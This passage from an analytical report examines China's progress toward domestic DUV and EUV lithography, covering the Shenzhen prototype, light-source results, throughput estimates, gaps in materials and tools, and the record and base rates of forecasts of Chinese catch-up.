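A teardown of a finished chip wouldn't prove that the Chinese scanner works, because it can measure a layer's pitch but not readily identify the make of scanner that printed it. Tom's Hardware suggests waiting for production wafers with published throughput and yield. Those figures may take a long time to appear, since SMIC doesn't even publish its 7nm capacity. Repeat orders from a fab that could still buy ASML machines would be strong evidence that the scanner works. If the MATCH Act passes, such orders will be weaker evidence, because fabs would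 have to buy whatever scanners were available.

A scanner delivered in December 2026 could begin 28nm production around the end of 2027 if all went well. In 2025 Tom's Hardware expected no sub-10nm chips from SMIC on Chinese scanners before 2030, because the toolmaker would first have to improve the machine's overlay and precision. The production plans reported since then suggest there will be more machines, but they don't address overlay, so 2030 is still a reasonable earliest date for volume production of such chips. The AI Futures Project's median estimate for a commercially viable machine of this kind is 2035.

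### The less visible gaps

Metrology may be a more immediate problem than lithography, because Chinese fabs have found American inspection tools harder to get than scanners. Lin and colleagues report that Chinese suppliers' sales of process-control equipment, which includes metrology, grew by 63% in 2025, but from a very low base. Revenue in China at the American specialist KLA fell by a high single-digit percentage that year. Lin and colleagues think this was because Chinese fabs had bought early rather than because they were switching to Chinese tools, since KLA faced very little local competition.

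A Chinese scanner also needs a track beside it. Tokyo Electron has about 90% of the world market for tracks. Kingsemi, the main Chinese supplier, has reached 28nm, so a fully Chinese 7nm line would need advances in both the track and the scanner.

Resist is the least developed of the Chinese materials described here. Four Japanese companies hold 72.5% of the market for the type used with 193 nm light, and Tom's Hardware puts Chinese suppliers' share of the immersion version at under 1%. Xuzhou B&C offers products for 45 nm to 28 nm that it says can be extended to 14 nm, and its chairman expects mass production of China's core advanced resists to take another five years. Resist degrades in storage, so a fab can't stockpile a decade's supply, as it can with scanners. A Japanese ban on resist exports could therefore stop a production line within months, even if every machine on it still worked.

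Spare parts are a more encouraging case for China. After Lam Research had to stop servicing some of its machines in China in 2023, Naura developed replacements for their electrostatic chucks, which hold the wafer during processing. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese fabs also keep older ASML scanners running with independent engineers and grey-market parts. Copying works best for fairly simple parts that wear out often, such as chucks, which are much easier to copy than projection lenses.

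Design software limits the number of wafers China can make less than other imported tools do. Chip designers rely mainly on American programs to lay out circuits, and fabs need related software to split a layer among several masks and correct the shapes on them. The best-known Chinese supplier is Empyrean, and the third phase of the Big Fund is shifting money towards lithography and design software. If Chinese companies lost access to foreign updates, they would take longer to develop new chips and processes, but they could still make masks for existing lines with the programs they already have.

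## Building a Chinese EUV machine

Even with an excellent Chinese immersion scanner, SMIC would still depend on multi-patterning, which an EUV machine would largely avoid. China has a prototype that generates EUV light, but as of early December 2026 there is no good public evidence that it has exposed a wafer. ASML took 12 to 13 years to get from its first complete prototypes to volume production.

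### How an EUV scanner works

ASML's EUV machines make their light from tin. A generator shoots droplets of molten tin through a vacuum chamber, and a laser hits 50,000 of them every second, according to *Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022), ASML's own history of the project. A weak laser pulse first flattens each droplet into a disc, and a stronger one then turns the disc into a plasma at about 200,000 °C. Tin atoms in the plasma that have lost between 7 and 14 electrons give off light at a wavelength of 13.5 nm.

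Only a small share of the laser's energy, called the conversion efficiency, becomes usable EUV light. *40% boost in extreme ultraviolet conversion efficiency* (Nagahama, Nishimiya and colleagues, 2026) puts this share at 6% to 7% in the most powerful source of this type.

Almost every material, including air and glass, absorbs EUV light, so the light has to travel through a vacuum and be directed by mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror is a stack of very thin layers of molybdenum and silicon. A collector mirror gathers the light from the plasma and directs it to a point called the intermediate focus, where it enters the scanner. More mirrors shape the beam and send it to the mask, and another six shrink the mask's pattern to a quarter of its size and project it onto the wafer.

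The mirrors waste most of the light. Mizoguchi (2025), in *半導体量産露光機用ハイパワーEUV光源の現状と今後の展望*, a Japanese review of EUV sources, puts their reflectivity at about 68%. If the scanner has four mirrors before the mask (an assumption), the light reflects 11 times after the intermediate focus, counting the mask:

with 68% mirrors: 0.68^11 ≈ 1.4% of the light reaches the wafer

with 65% mirrors: 0.65^11 ≈ 0.9%

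A small shortfall in mirror quality would therefore cost China nearly 40% of its light.

The mask is a mirror with a pattern of absorbing material on top. Even a tiny flaw buried in its layers can print on every chip. *EUV*, an ASML status report (Benschop, 2010), described inspection tools that could find bumps only 3.4 nm high.

During exposure, one stage moves the mask while another moves the wafer, and both must stay within a few nanometres of their intended positions. The vacuum makes this harder because many ordinary materials release gas in it. ASML had to rethink which materials it could use and how to clean them.

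Finally, the resist has to record the pattern. A 13.5 nm photon carries about 14 times as much energy as a 193 nm one, so the same dose of energy arrives in far fewer photons. Random variation in where they land makes the pattern's edges rough. A higher dose reduces the roughness, but each wafer then takes longer to expose unless the source is brighter.

| Part | What production needs | Best Chinese result reported |
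|---|---|---|
| Light source | 250 W or more, day after day | About 100 W, or over 15 W for 100 hours |
| Mirrors | About 68% reflectivity and extreme smoothness | Working optics in one prototype, still in need of much refinement |
| Mask | Almost no printable flaws | No production-scale result known |
| Stages | Overlay of about 3 nm or better | No EUV figure known |
| Resist | Fine detail, smooth edges and high sensitivity together | No production-scale result known |

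Most news about Chinese EUV concerns the light source, which is only the first item in the table. ASML's experience suggests that solving one problem exposes the next. Benschop's yearly lists of the industry's most serious EUV problems rank resist first in 2005, the source first from 2006 to 2008, and masks first in 2009.

### The Shenzhen prototype

The best evidence of a Chinese EUV machine comes from Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025). Two people with knowledge of the project told Reuters that a team in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen completed a prototype in early 2025. It generates EUV light but had made no working chips by December 2025. The government wants working chips from it by 2028, while people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic.

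Former ASML engineers built the Chinese machine by reverse-engineering ASML's. Sources said the project would have been nearly impossible without these engineers, some of whom work under false names. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble components from EUV and DUV machines, with a camera filming each desk. Huawei coordinates a network of companies and state institutes involving thousands of engineers.

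The prototype fills almost an entire factory floor, whereas ASML's machine is about the size of a school bus. After failing to match that size, the team built a much larger machine to get more power. Its size alone would not prevent it from making chips. China could put oversized scanners in purpose-built factories, although the scanners would cost more to house and probably more to maintain.

The sources identified optics as the main weakness. ASML buys its mirrors from the German company Zeiss, which needs months to make them. Heise's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system* illustrates their precision by saying that if one of the mirrors were as large as the Earth, its biggest bump would be the size of a toy car. The Changchun Institute of Optics, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, got the EUV light into the prototype's optical system, which made the machine operational.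 Nobody has published the reflectivity or smoothness of the prototype's mirrors.

Trivium China's *China reportedly builds protype EUV light source* (2025) treats what the team has built as a light source, while Reuters calls it a prototype of the whole machine. Reuters' account of the Changchun optics suggests that it is more than a light source. In August 2026 Tom's Hardware wrote that the machine had not exposed a wafer, but Reuters' sources said only that it had produced no working chips. The team could have printed test lines on wafers without making a chip or telling anyone outside the team.

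Much of the Reuters account depends on two anonymous people, though a third confirmed some of it. The state-aligned Global Times mocked Reuters for relying on unnamed sources but, as Asia Times points out, did not deny that the laboratory exists.

A working prototype also would not show that China can make these machines in quantity. The team salvages parts from old ASML equipment, buys others second-hand through intermediaries, and uses restricted components from Nikon and Canon. That may be enough for one machine, but a factory would need dozens of matching machines and a steady supply of spare parts, which auctions of old equipment can't provide.

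### Comparing the light sources

| Source | Method | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| ASML, in production | Carbon dioxide laser on tin droplets | About 600 W |
| ASML, demonstrated | The same | 1,000 W |
| Lin Nan's group | Solid-state laser on tin | 3.42% conversion efficiency |
| Harbin Institute of Technology | Electric discharge through tin, with a laser's help | About 100 W |
| Langdao Silex | 1,000 W laser producing a plasma | Over 15 W |
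| Tsinghua University | Electrons circulating in a ring | Concept only |

Lin Nan, a former ASML scientist, led one of the best-documented Chinese efforts. His group reported a conversion efficiency of 3.42% in March 2025, and Asia Times puts the commercial standard at 5.5%. The group thinks it could eventually reach 6%, but this is uncertain because *Enhanced Extreme Ultraviolet Emission from Laser-heated Blow-Off Tin Plasmas* (2026) reports that near-infrared lasers like Lin's achieve less than 30% of the efficiency that theory predicts. Nagahama and colleagues cite an experiment that reached 4.7% at a similar wavelength with several beams.

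The 5.5% standard may be less of an obstacle because some solid-state lasers use electricity more efficiently than carbon dioxide lasers. A carbon dioxide laser turns about 3% of its electricity into laser light, while some solid-state lasers turn 10% to 15%. If Lin's laser were that efficient, it could produce about twice as much EUV light as ASML's system from the same electricity, even at 3.42%.

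Power is the harder problem. At 3.42% efficiency, a 250 W EUV source needs at least 7,300 W of laser light, even if no EUV is lost on the way to the scanner. Lin's published result is an efficiency and doesn't establish that his laser could run near that power. Nagahama and colleagues work with longer-wavelength solid-state lasers, and the most powerful they cite averages 270 W. Heat damages the lasers' crystals and optics, which limits how far engineers can raise the power.

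Harbin's 100 W would be much closer to what a factory needs, but the figure comes from Chinese media and doesn't fit other evidence. TechInsights' *China's EUV "DeepSeek Moment"* compares a Chinese source of this type with Western technology from 15 years earlier and says it is 20 times less powerful. If the comparison is with ASML's 500 to 600 W, the Chinese source would produce 25 to 30 W. A paper from the Harbin institute, *13.5 nm放电Xe等离子体极紫外光源*, describes a prototype that uses xenon instead of tin and fires 1,000 times a second, a fiftieth of the rate Hofman gives for ASML's source.

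ASML used discharge sources too. Its 2006 prototypes had one, and TechInsights says that a later scanner with such a source went to the Belgian research centre imec in 2011. ASML chose laser-driven sources for production because they could reach much higher power. Some analysts quoted by Asia Times also think that physics makes discharge sources hard to scale up, and that they suit mask inspection better than chipmaking. (An even weaker claim, in a forum post by tphuang, in *Chinese semiconductor thread II*, gives a Suzhou company with Harbin roots a 120 W prototype.)

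Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up founded in 2024, showed a prototype EUV light source at an industrial fair in October 2026. EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai* reports that staff put its domestic content at 90% and said mass production was three to five years away. The company's product page lists output above 15 W and more than 100 hours of continuous operation for one model, though it is unclear whether that was the model on display.

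Langdao doesn't state where it measured the 15 W, but the figure probably describes light near the plasma. The usable power would then be lower, because a source loses light before the intermediate focus. HardverFokusz.hu's *Kínai EUV fényforrás prototípust mutattak be* (2026) gives a conversion efficiency above 2%, so the 1,000 W laser should produce a little over 20 W of EUV light. Even if a mirror with 68% reflectivity caught all of a 20 W output, less than 14 W would reach the scanner.

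The 100-hour run is modest too. At 15 W it would produce 5.4 million joules in total, whereas Benschop's list of problems for 2008 includes getting a source to deliver 5 million joules every day. Langdao is also developing a more powerful model, which HardverFokusz.hu says has passed the proof-of-principle stage.

Tsinghua University proposes producing EUV light from electrons instead of tin plasma. The electrons would circulate in a ring 100 to 150 metres around, in bunches so short that their light waves reinforce one another. No tin debris would coat the mirrors, and a large source might feed several scanners. Tom's Hardware describes the proposal as still an academic project. Accelerator sources are also at an early stage elsewhere. The American start-up xLight expects to have a working prototype by 2028, according to TrendForce.

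### From watts to wafers per hour

A scanner spends part of its time exposing each wafer and the rest moving and aligning it. More power shortens only the exposure:

seconds per wafer = handling time + light energy needed ÷ source power

Two published throughput figures for ASML's first volume-production EUV machines allow a rough estimate of the handling time and light energy needed per wafer. CDRinfo's *ASML 3400B Production Platform For EUVL Ready For Shipping* (2017) gives 104 wafers an hour at 148 W, and Hofman gives 125 an hour at 250 W, equivalent to 34.6 and 28.8 seconds per wafer. Solving for both quantities gives about 20 seconds and 2,100 joules.

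At 15 W, the same scanner would take 20 + 2,100 ÷ 15 = 160 seconds per wafer, and so process about 22 wafers an hour. But that assumes ASML's 2018 optics and stages. According to Benschop, ASML's 2006 prototypes processed about 4 wafers an hour at about 8 W, with a resist that needed only a third of the dose ASML planned for production. At the production dose, they would have needed about 21,600 joules per wafer, ten times as much as the later machines.

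| Source power | Wafers per hour, scanner like ASML's of 2018 | Wafers per hour, scanner like ASML's of 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 W (Langdao) | 22 | 2.5 |
| 100 W (Harbin) | 88 | 15 |
| 250 W | 127 | 34 |

The second column overstates what China can do today, because it combines a Chinese source with Zeiss mirrors. The rest of the scanner matters at least as much as the source. With 2006-style equipment, a scanner would process only 34 wafers an hour even with a 250 W source.

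Slow EUV machines could still be useful to China. Suppose a 5nm-class process uses EUV for ten layers and each scanner is available 85% of the time. A machine that exposes 22 wafers an hour could support production of about 1,300 wafers a month, so producing 20,000 wafers a month would take 15 machines. At 2.5 wafers an hour, it would take about 130. TSMC would have no use for either machine, but China might accept the slower pace if one EUV exposure replaced as many as five DUV exposures.

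ASML is raising its own throughput target. TrendForce's *ASML Reportedly Demonstrates EUV Light Source That Could Lift Chip Output 50%* (2026) reports that customers should be able to process about 330 wafers an hour on each machine by the end of the decade. That leaves about 11 seconds for each wafer, so ASML will have to shorten the handling time as well as raise the light source's power.

### From first light to volume production

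An EUV project still has several steps to complete after it produces light. Exposing a wafer shows that the source, mirrors, mask, wafer stage and resist can work together. For a chip to work, the printed layer must also line up with the others, though early test chips may use EUV for only one layer. On a pilot line, a chipmaker runs the machine repeatedly and learns what breaks. Volume production requires doing all of this at a usable speed and yield.

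| Stage | ASML | China |
|---|---|---|
| EUV light | Dutch laboratory images in 1990; ASML's prototype project from 2001 | Shenzhen, early 2025 |
| First exposed wafer | Complete prototypes shipped in August 2006 | None confirmed |
| First working chip | Test chips in spring 2008 | Official target 2028; insiders think 2030 |
| Pilot line | Pre-production machine at Samsung in 2010 | No date |
| Volume production | 2018–2019 | No date |

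Sources disagree about when ASML built its first working EUV prototype, which affects comparisons with China. Reuters and Heise date it to 2001, but Hofman says a small group only began work on a prototype that year and finished it in 2006. ASML (2008) also calls the tools it shipped in August 2006 the industry's first full-field EUV exposure tools. The Shenzhen machine would therefore appear about five years further from production if compared with ASML in 2001 rather than 2006. It is probably somewhere between ASML's 2001 and 2006 stages, since it has some working optics but no confirmed exposures.

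ASML's longest delay came after the pilot stage. It had test chips within two years of shipping the prototypes, but took another ten or eleven years to reach commercial production. Much of that time went into developing the light source. Benschop's 2010 roadmap listed a machine for 2012 with more than 250 W and 125 wafers an hour, but ASML did not support that speed in volume production until 2018. Chipmakers also needed time to develop masks, resist and design software for the new machines.

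China could develop an EUV machine faster than ASML did because it knows that the approach works, can study finished machines, and has hired people who solved many of the problems before. Jeff Koch, a SemiAnalysis analyst and former ASML engineer, told Reuters that "they aren't starting from zero". A lack of money is unlikely to stop the project, because ASML's EUV research and development cost little more than €6 billion over 17 years, a small fraction of the funding in the Big Fund's third phase.

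ASML could buy mirrors from Zeiss and lasers from the German company TRUMPF, and its customers tested early machines in some of the world's best fabs. Chinese engineers have to replace those suppliers while they build the scanner. If working chips appeared between 2028 and 2030 and the remaining steps took China as long as they took ASML, volume production would begin around 2038 to 2041.

### Reading Chinese announcements

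In March 2025 TrendForce and other outlets relayed a rumour that Huawei would begin trial production with a Chinese EUV machine that year and start manufacturing in 2026. Trial production would have put China at the pilot stage, but the Reuters investigation nine months later found a machine that had not yet made a chip.

Huawei executive Richard Yu has since contradicted the rumour as well, telling foreign journalists on 29 September 2026 that China was developing EUV machines but still relied on DUV, as IT之家's *余承东：EUV光刻机是制造先进芯片的关键，国内目前正在研发* (2026) reports. WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026) presented the remark as confirmation that China was developing the technology, while ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Admits China Lacks EUV Hardware, Bets on Radical 'Logic Folding' Architecture* (2026) presented it as an admission that China had none. Yu gave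 no date, so his remark supports only the claim that work is under way.

The results from Lin, Harbin and Langdao all belong to the light stage, however close to production they sound. Langdao's "three to five years" refers only to the light source, which might be in mass production between 2029 and 2031. Someone would still have to build a scanner around it. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* also distinguishes between the source and the scanner.

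Besides attracting state money, such announcements may be aimed at Washington. In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026), Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University, says they look like a message that export restrictions are pointless. Ahn also mentions a South Korean company, Esol, that has made EUV light and printed a pattern with it, but nobody takes this as a sign that Esol will soon sell production scanners.

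But public announcements can also understate progress, because the most important work is secret. Outsiders learned about the Shenzhen machine months after its completion, and only because people talked to Reuters. Langdao exhibits at trade fairs but may be well behind the secret project. A year without news is therefore weak evidence that the Shenzhen team has not exposed a wafer.

Useful evidence of progress would include figures that are hard to fake or misinterpret, such as a light source's power at the intermediate focus over weeks of operation. For a scanner, it would include printed patterns with their line width and overlay, and later the number of wafers exposed each month. ASML's two 2006 prototypes exposed more than 3,000 research wafers between the start of 2008 and early 2010, and their monthly rate rose from about 50 to 250. A similar increase in Shenzhen would be much stronger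 evidence than another light source, as would a second machine, especially one built without salvaged parts.

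## How forecasts of Chinese catch-up have changed

The 2028 target for the Shenzhen machine is one of many dates that officials, analysts and executives have set for China's progress in chips since 2014. Enough of those dates have passed to see how the forecasts went wrong. Chinese 7nm chips came earlier than many outsiders expected, while China's planners and some forecasters expected Chinese lithography machines too soon.

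### China's own targets

In June 2014 the State Council, China's cabinet, called for mass production at 32/28nm by 2015 and at 16/14nm by 2020, according to a table from SEMI. SMIC roughly met the second date when it began making 14nm chips in late 2019, in small volumes and on imported machines.

A year later, a government committee set goals for equipment in its roadmap for Made in China 2025, an industrial strategy. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* lists three for lithography:

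- Chinese companies would supply half of the country's 90nm machines before 2020. They missed this by a wide margin, since the AI Futures Project finds no commercial sales of SMEE's 90nm scanner.
- They would make immersion DUV machines before 2025. SMIC was testing one in September 2025 and production began in 2026, so the first machines came a year or two late. There is no public sign that any fab has qualified one.
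- They would make EUV machines before 2030. So far there is one prototype.

*Roadmap of Major Technical Domains for Made in China 2025*, whose chip section CSET translated in 2020, includes no node finer than 14nm. SMIC went beyond the plan when it made 7nm-class chips in 2022, while Chinese toolmakers fell behind the plan. In a 2024 review cited by CSIS, the brokerage Bernstein similarly expected China to beat its targets for chip design and manufacturing but thought it might miss those for equipment and materials.

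China also missed its best-known target, to meet 70% of its own chip demand by 2025, though it is hard to tell by how much. Nikkei Asia's *‘Made in China’ chip drive falls far short of 70% self-sufficiency* reported a private estimate of 16%. Wei Shaojun of the China Semiconductor Industry Association put the rate at 41.4% in 2022, according to Tom's Hardware's *Goals of 'Made in China 2025' Are Unachievable*. Manners (2026), in *China plan for 80% semiconductor self-sufficiency*, gives about 33% for 2024. These figures can't all measure the same thing. The 2015 roadmap started from 41%, so a forecaster who mixed the series could conclude that China's self-sufficiency had fallen.

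Announcements about all-Chinese production lines have a worse record. *China sets eyes on advanced chip production* (2021), published in May by the state news site China.org.cn, reported that a "homegrown" 28nm process would enter mass production that year and a 14nm one in 2022. SMIC already made both kinds of chip on imported machines, so "homegrown" presumably meant made with Chinese equipment. Five years later, Chinese chip executives were still listing stable 14nm production as a goal for 2030.

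### Before and after the first 7nm chips

In an April 2020 paper for the Brookings Institution, Khan and Flynn put almost all Chinese chipmaking capacity more than a decade behind the state of the art and thought that mass production of the most advanced chips required EUV. Both statements were reasonable, but within about two years SMIC was shipping 7nm-class chips, only four years after TSMC. The capacity estimate could still be right, because a country's best production line can be several years ahead of its typical one.

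US policy also relied on an implicit forecast that 7nm production would need special machines. The "uniquely required" rule of December 2020 would have stopped SMIC's 7nm production only if that were true, and it was not. By January 2023, some analysts understood this risk and thought DUV machines could come close to the capabilities of EUV (Fortune, 2023).

The debate intensified in September 2023, after Huawei released a phone with the Kirin 9000S, a chip made on SMIC's N+2 process. Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, told Congress that month that she had no evidence of Chinese 7nm production at scale. Some commentators put SMIC's yield at only 10%.

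Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023), in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, rejected the 10% yield figure. Their sources gave a defect density of about 0.14 per cm², which implies an 82% yield for a 140 mm² phone chip under the Poisson model. A 10% yield would need about 1.6 defects per cm², nearly twelve times as many. The plausible range for SMIC's lines today is 0.15 to 0.3, so 0.14 was probably somewhat optimistic for 2023, but far closer than 1.6.

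They also forecast capacity. SMIC's first 7nm fab was to have 15 immersion scanners by mid-2024. If each wafer needed 60 exposures and each scanner managed 165 an hour, then:

15 × 165 × 720 hours ÷ 60 ≈ 30,000 wafers a month

This assumes no time for maintenance. At 85% uptime, the figure is about 25,000. Both figures are consistent with later estimates for 2025, which centre on 22,000 to 30,000.

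These forecasters correctly judged how far DUV could go, but they underestimated how hard the next node would be. They expected a "true 5nm based chip in 2025 or 2026", made on a process they called N+3, with more than 130 million transistors per mm². N+3 arrived in late 2025 with 113.4 million per mm², which makes it another 7nm-class process.

### Forecasts of Chinese machines

Most other forecasts concern lithography machines, and their sources vary widely. CSET surveyed seven experts in 2021. Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, gave his view in interviews in 2024. That autumn the RAND Forecasting Initiative, which collects predictions from a crowd of volunteers, asked *Will a Chinese organization produce DUV (ArFi) photolithography machines* (2024) and *Will a Chinese organization produce EUV photolithography machines* (2024). On Metaculus, a similar site, the user DerMannOhneEigenschaften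 asked *Will a Chinese firm market an EUV photolithography machine before 2033?* (2023). Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis made his forecast in a podcast interview in March 2026.

| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Claim | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | CSET's experts | When China would have an internationally competitive lithography industry | Too vague to settle |
| 2024 | Fouquet | China is 10 to 15 years behind | Names no date |
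| November 2024 | RAND crowd | 37% chance of a Chinese immersion DUV machine that handles 140 wafers an hour before 2026 | No sign that it happened |
| November 2024 | RAND crowd | 45% chance of a Chinese EUV machine that handles 90 wafers an hour before 2030 | Open |
| About September 2025 | Metaculus users | 80% chance that a Chinese firm markets an EUV machine before 2033 | Open |
| March 2026 | Dylan Patel | All-Chinese DUV machines by 2030, and EUV machines that work but not in quantity | Open |

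CSET's question has no clear answer because a company can be competitive in one kind of machine and absent from another. The survey was more useful on causes. The AI Futures Project reports that the experts rated skilled people as China's main bottleneck, about as important as investment, blueprints and access to machines for inspection combined. The Shenzhen team's dependence on former ASML engineers supports their view.

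ASML CEO Fouquet's estimate that China is "10 to 15 years behind" could imply very different dates. ASML's customers began making chips with EUV in volume in 2019. If China is 10 to 15 years behind that date, it would reach that stage between 2029 and 2034. If it needs 10 to 15 years from the 2024 interview, it would do so between 2034 and 2039. Fouquet may have meant neither. Quartz quotes him on "advanced technology" in general, while Tom's Hardware's *ASML CEO says China is 10 to 15 years behind* reports that he attributes the lag to the ban on EUV exports. SMIC's best chips were only about five years behind at the time.

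Fouquet also has a commercial interest in the debate, because ASML would lose sales if governments tightened the controls. By May 2026 he was warning that tighter controls would push China to build competing tools, according to Global Times' *ASML CEO says tighter curbs to push China toward creating competing tools* (2026). Both claims can be true.

RAND's question about DUV excluded machines used only for research, prototypes or demonstrations. Tom's Hardware reported that Yuliangsheng, the start-up whose scanner SMIC was testing, had delivered three machines by late 2025, but only for tests. The 37% probability looks high for an industry that had 13 months left and no immersion scanner in commercial use, although one outcome can't prove it was wrong.

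RAND later compared a crowd's forecasts with those of an expert workshop and found the experts slightly more accurate, according to ThinkTankWeekly's *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap* (2026). This is weak evidence for preferring experts, because the questions concerned 2026 and 2030, and only the 2026 outcomes could have been known when RAND compared the forecasts.

Dylan Patel said China would "for sure" have all-Chinese DUV machines by 2030, but called his guess of about 100 a year a "shot in the dark". To make 100 in 2030, China would have to raise production by 71% a year from the 20 machines planned for 2027 and stop buying lenses, projection optics and stages from Japan. He thought the error bars for 2035 were too wide for a useful estimate, but saw no reason why China could not catch up "drastically" if AI progress is slow enough.

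### Errors that recur

Forecasters have repeatedly assumed that the way a machine is normally used is the most it can do. They associated 7nm and below with EUV because TSMC moved to EUV soon after 7nm, although TSMC's first 7nm process used DUV. By 2035, SMIC may therefore get more out of its existing scanners than their specifications suggest. But each further step costs more than the last, as the missed 5nm forecast illustrates.

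Announced dates have been too early far more often than too late. For example, Huawei's EUV machine was rumoured to be due for trial production in 2025 and manufacturing in 2026. TrendForce's *Korean Expert Predicts “Chinese ASML” by 2030* (2026) repeated both dates a year later, after Reuters had described a prototype that had not yet made a chip.

Another common error is to compare forecasts of different milestones. The Reuters report on the Shenzhen machine (as copied on SemiWiki) describes 2030 as years earlier than analysts had expected, because they thought China would need a decade. But the 2030 date is for making working chips with a prototype, while the analysts' estimate was for matching the West.

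Progress in one kind of equipment also leads people to expect it in others. American Affairs (2026) declares that the era of Chinese ascendancy in chipmaking equipment has arrived. That is a defensible reading of the sales of etching and cleaning tools, but those sales provide almost no evidence about scanners, which Feldgoise and Dohmen of CSET still call "the critical chokepoint".

### Adding ASML's development times to Chinese dates

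The AI Futures Project and The Substrate published the most explicit public forecast in June 2026. It uses ASML's history as a base rate, a starting estimate from past cases that a forecaster then adjusts. The forecast takes the time ASML or the wider industry took to get from an early stage to volume production and adds it to the date when China reached the same stage.

It applies this to large-scale commercial use of Chinese immersion DUV machines at 7nm and of Chinese EUV machines at 5nm. A prototype or a few working chips would not meet either milestone.

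| Milestone | Time taken elsewhere | Chinese starting date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7nm with DUV | First DUV research machine (1988) to TSMC's 7nm (2018): 30 years | SMEE's founding, 2002 | 2032 |
| 7nm with DUV | ASML's first DUV machine (1991) to TSMC's 7nm: 27 years | SMEE's first DUV machine, 2011 | 2038 |
| 7nm with DUV | ASML's machines of 2007 to its NXT:1980Di (2015): 8 years | Yuliangsheng's prototype, 2025 | 2033 |
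| 7nm with DUV | ASML's machines of 2007 to TSMC's 7nm: 11 years | Yuliangsheng's prototype, 2025 | 2036 |
| 5nm with EUV | Start of a US-led consortium (1997) to TSMC's 5nm (2020): 23 years | Made in China 2025, 2015 | 2038 |
| 5nm with EUV | The same 23 years | Huawei's push into equipment, 2021 | 2044 |
| 5nm with EUV | ASML's demonstration machines of 2008 to TSMC's 5nm: 12 years | Shenzhen prototype, 2025 | 2037 |
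| 5nm with EUV | ASML's demonstration machines of 2006 to TSMC's 5nm: 14 years | Shenzhen prototype, 2025 | 2039 |

The first two rows for each milestone compare whole industries, and the other two compare particular machines. With midpoints taken as medians, both approaches give about 2035 for DUV. For EUV, the industry comparison gives 2041 and the machine comparison 2038.

Each starting date involves a judgement. The founding of SMEE, for example, coincided with a state project to build a DUV scanner. That project failed, and the state launched another in 2008. Counting the 30 years from 2008 would move the earliest DUV date from 2032 to 2038. SMEE also began almost from scratch, whereas ASML grew out of an existing effort at the Dutch electronics company Philips.

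The Chinese government set a goal of developing EUV lithography in 2015, but serious work began in 2021. Huawei lost access to TSMC in September 2020 and turned to Chinese equipment. In 2021 it began working with the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and SiCarrier was founded.

The result depends just as much on which ASML machine the Shenzhen prototype is compared with. The lack of confirmed exposures suggests that the prototype is closer to ASML's position between 2001 and 2006 than to its later demonstration machines. If so, the same calculation gives 2039 to 2044.

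### One precedent

ASML is the only company that has brought EUV to market, and it sells 98.7% of immersion DUV machines. Its history alone can't show how much development times vary. ASML also succeeded in commercialising EUV where Canon and Nikon failed, so the ASML interval estimates how long China will take if it succeeds and leaves out the chance that it never does. The ranges in the forecast come from different choices of dates, so they aren't confidence intervals. Their close agreement supports the forecast less than it seems to, because every EUV calculation ends with the same event at TSMC.

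The interval probably reflects different things for DUV and EUV. ASML was already selling a 7nm-capable DUV machine in 2015, three years before TSMC's 7nm chips, and chipmakers had little use for one much earlier. The DUV interval therefore reflects the pace of the chip market as well as the difficulty of building the machine. SMIC already has a 7nm process and wants the scanners now, which is a reason to expect China to beat the DUV dates. Chipmakers wanted EUV machines for years before ASML could make them fast enough, so the EUV interval mainly reflects difficulty and would be harder to shorten.

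The base rate does help to reconcile forecasts that seem to disagree. ASML shipped a pre-production EUV machine in 2010 and its first high-volume model in 2017, which was ten years and three years before TSMC's 5nm chips. Subtracting those gaps from 2037–2039 gives:

a pre-production machine on the market: 2027–2029

a high-volume machine on the market: 2034–2036

Metaculus users can therefore be right that a Chinese firm will probably market an EUV machine before 2033, even if volume production comes in the late 2030s. The RAND crowd's 45% probability of a machine that handles 90 wafers an hour before 2030 is much harder to reconcile with volume production that late. Dylan Patel's forecast is in between. He thinks ASML took five to seven years to get from working EUV machines to mass production, so working Chinese machines in 2030 would lead to volume production between 2035 and 2037.

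### Reasons to expect it sooner

Chinese engineers can avoid repeating ASML's mistakes. ASML tried liquid xenon as the fuel for its extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light source before it settled on tin, and Chinese engineers can start with tin. They can also take apart the deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines in Chinese fabs, which helps most with making their own DUV machines.

Hired engineers bring knowledge that published designs don't contain. The AI Futures Project cites Liang Mong Song, who worked at TSMC and Samsung before he became co-chief executive of SMIC and turned it into a global competitor with the help of engineers he brought along.

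Espionage can supply drawings and software. Chinese hackers have broken into ASML several times, and a former employee took trade secrets to China, though ASML judged the loss unlikely to be material. CSIS cites a Dutch newspaper report that an employee who stole secrets now works for Huawei. It is hard to estimate how much time this saves, because engineers still have to make parts as precisely as the drawings specify.

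Uncertainty about whether EUV would ever be profitable slowed ASML's suppliers. State money removes this problem for Chinese suppliers, which know that the state wants the machines. Chinese demand could exceed 100 machines a year, while ASML's early EUV sales were in the tens. Chinese laboratories can also afford to pursue alternatives. Tsinghua University's plan to make EUV light with a particle accelerator has reportedly received funding for a test site, but the AI Futures Project advises heavy scepticism.

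AI could have the largest effect or very little. EUV machines run on millions of lines of code, and software also corrects masks and interprets measurements. Coding agents can already help with that work. More capable systems could improve simulations, run automated laboratories and choose better experiments. The AI Futures Project puts no number on the gain, but a simple formula shows what it depends on:

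new time = old time × (1 − f + f ÷ s)

Here f is the share of the remaining work that AI can speed up, and s is how many times faster that work becomes. Suppose volume EUV production is 12 years away, in 2038. If AI makes 30% of the work five times as fast, the wait falls to about 9 years, or 2035. If it does the same for 60% of the work, the wait falls to about 6 years, or 2032. Even if AI made the 30% instantaneous, it would save less than four years, because polishing mirrors, running light sources for months and processing test wafers would take as long as before.

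The share is therefore more important than the speed-up, and nobody has measured it. It is probably closer to 30% than to 60% while the work depends on new hardware, but robots and automated laboratories could raise it. ASML can use AI too, so developing a Chinese machine sooner would not necessarily narrow the gap.

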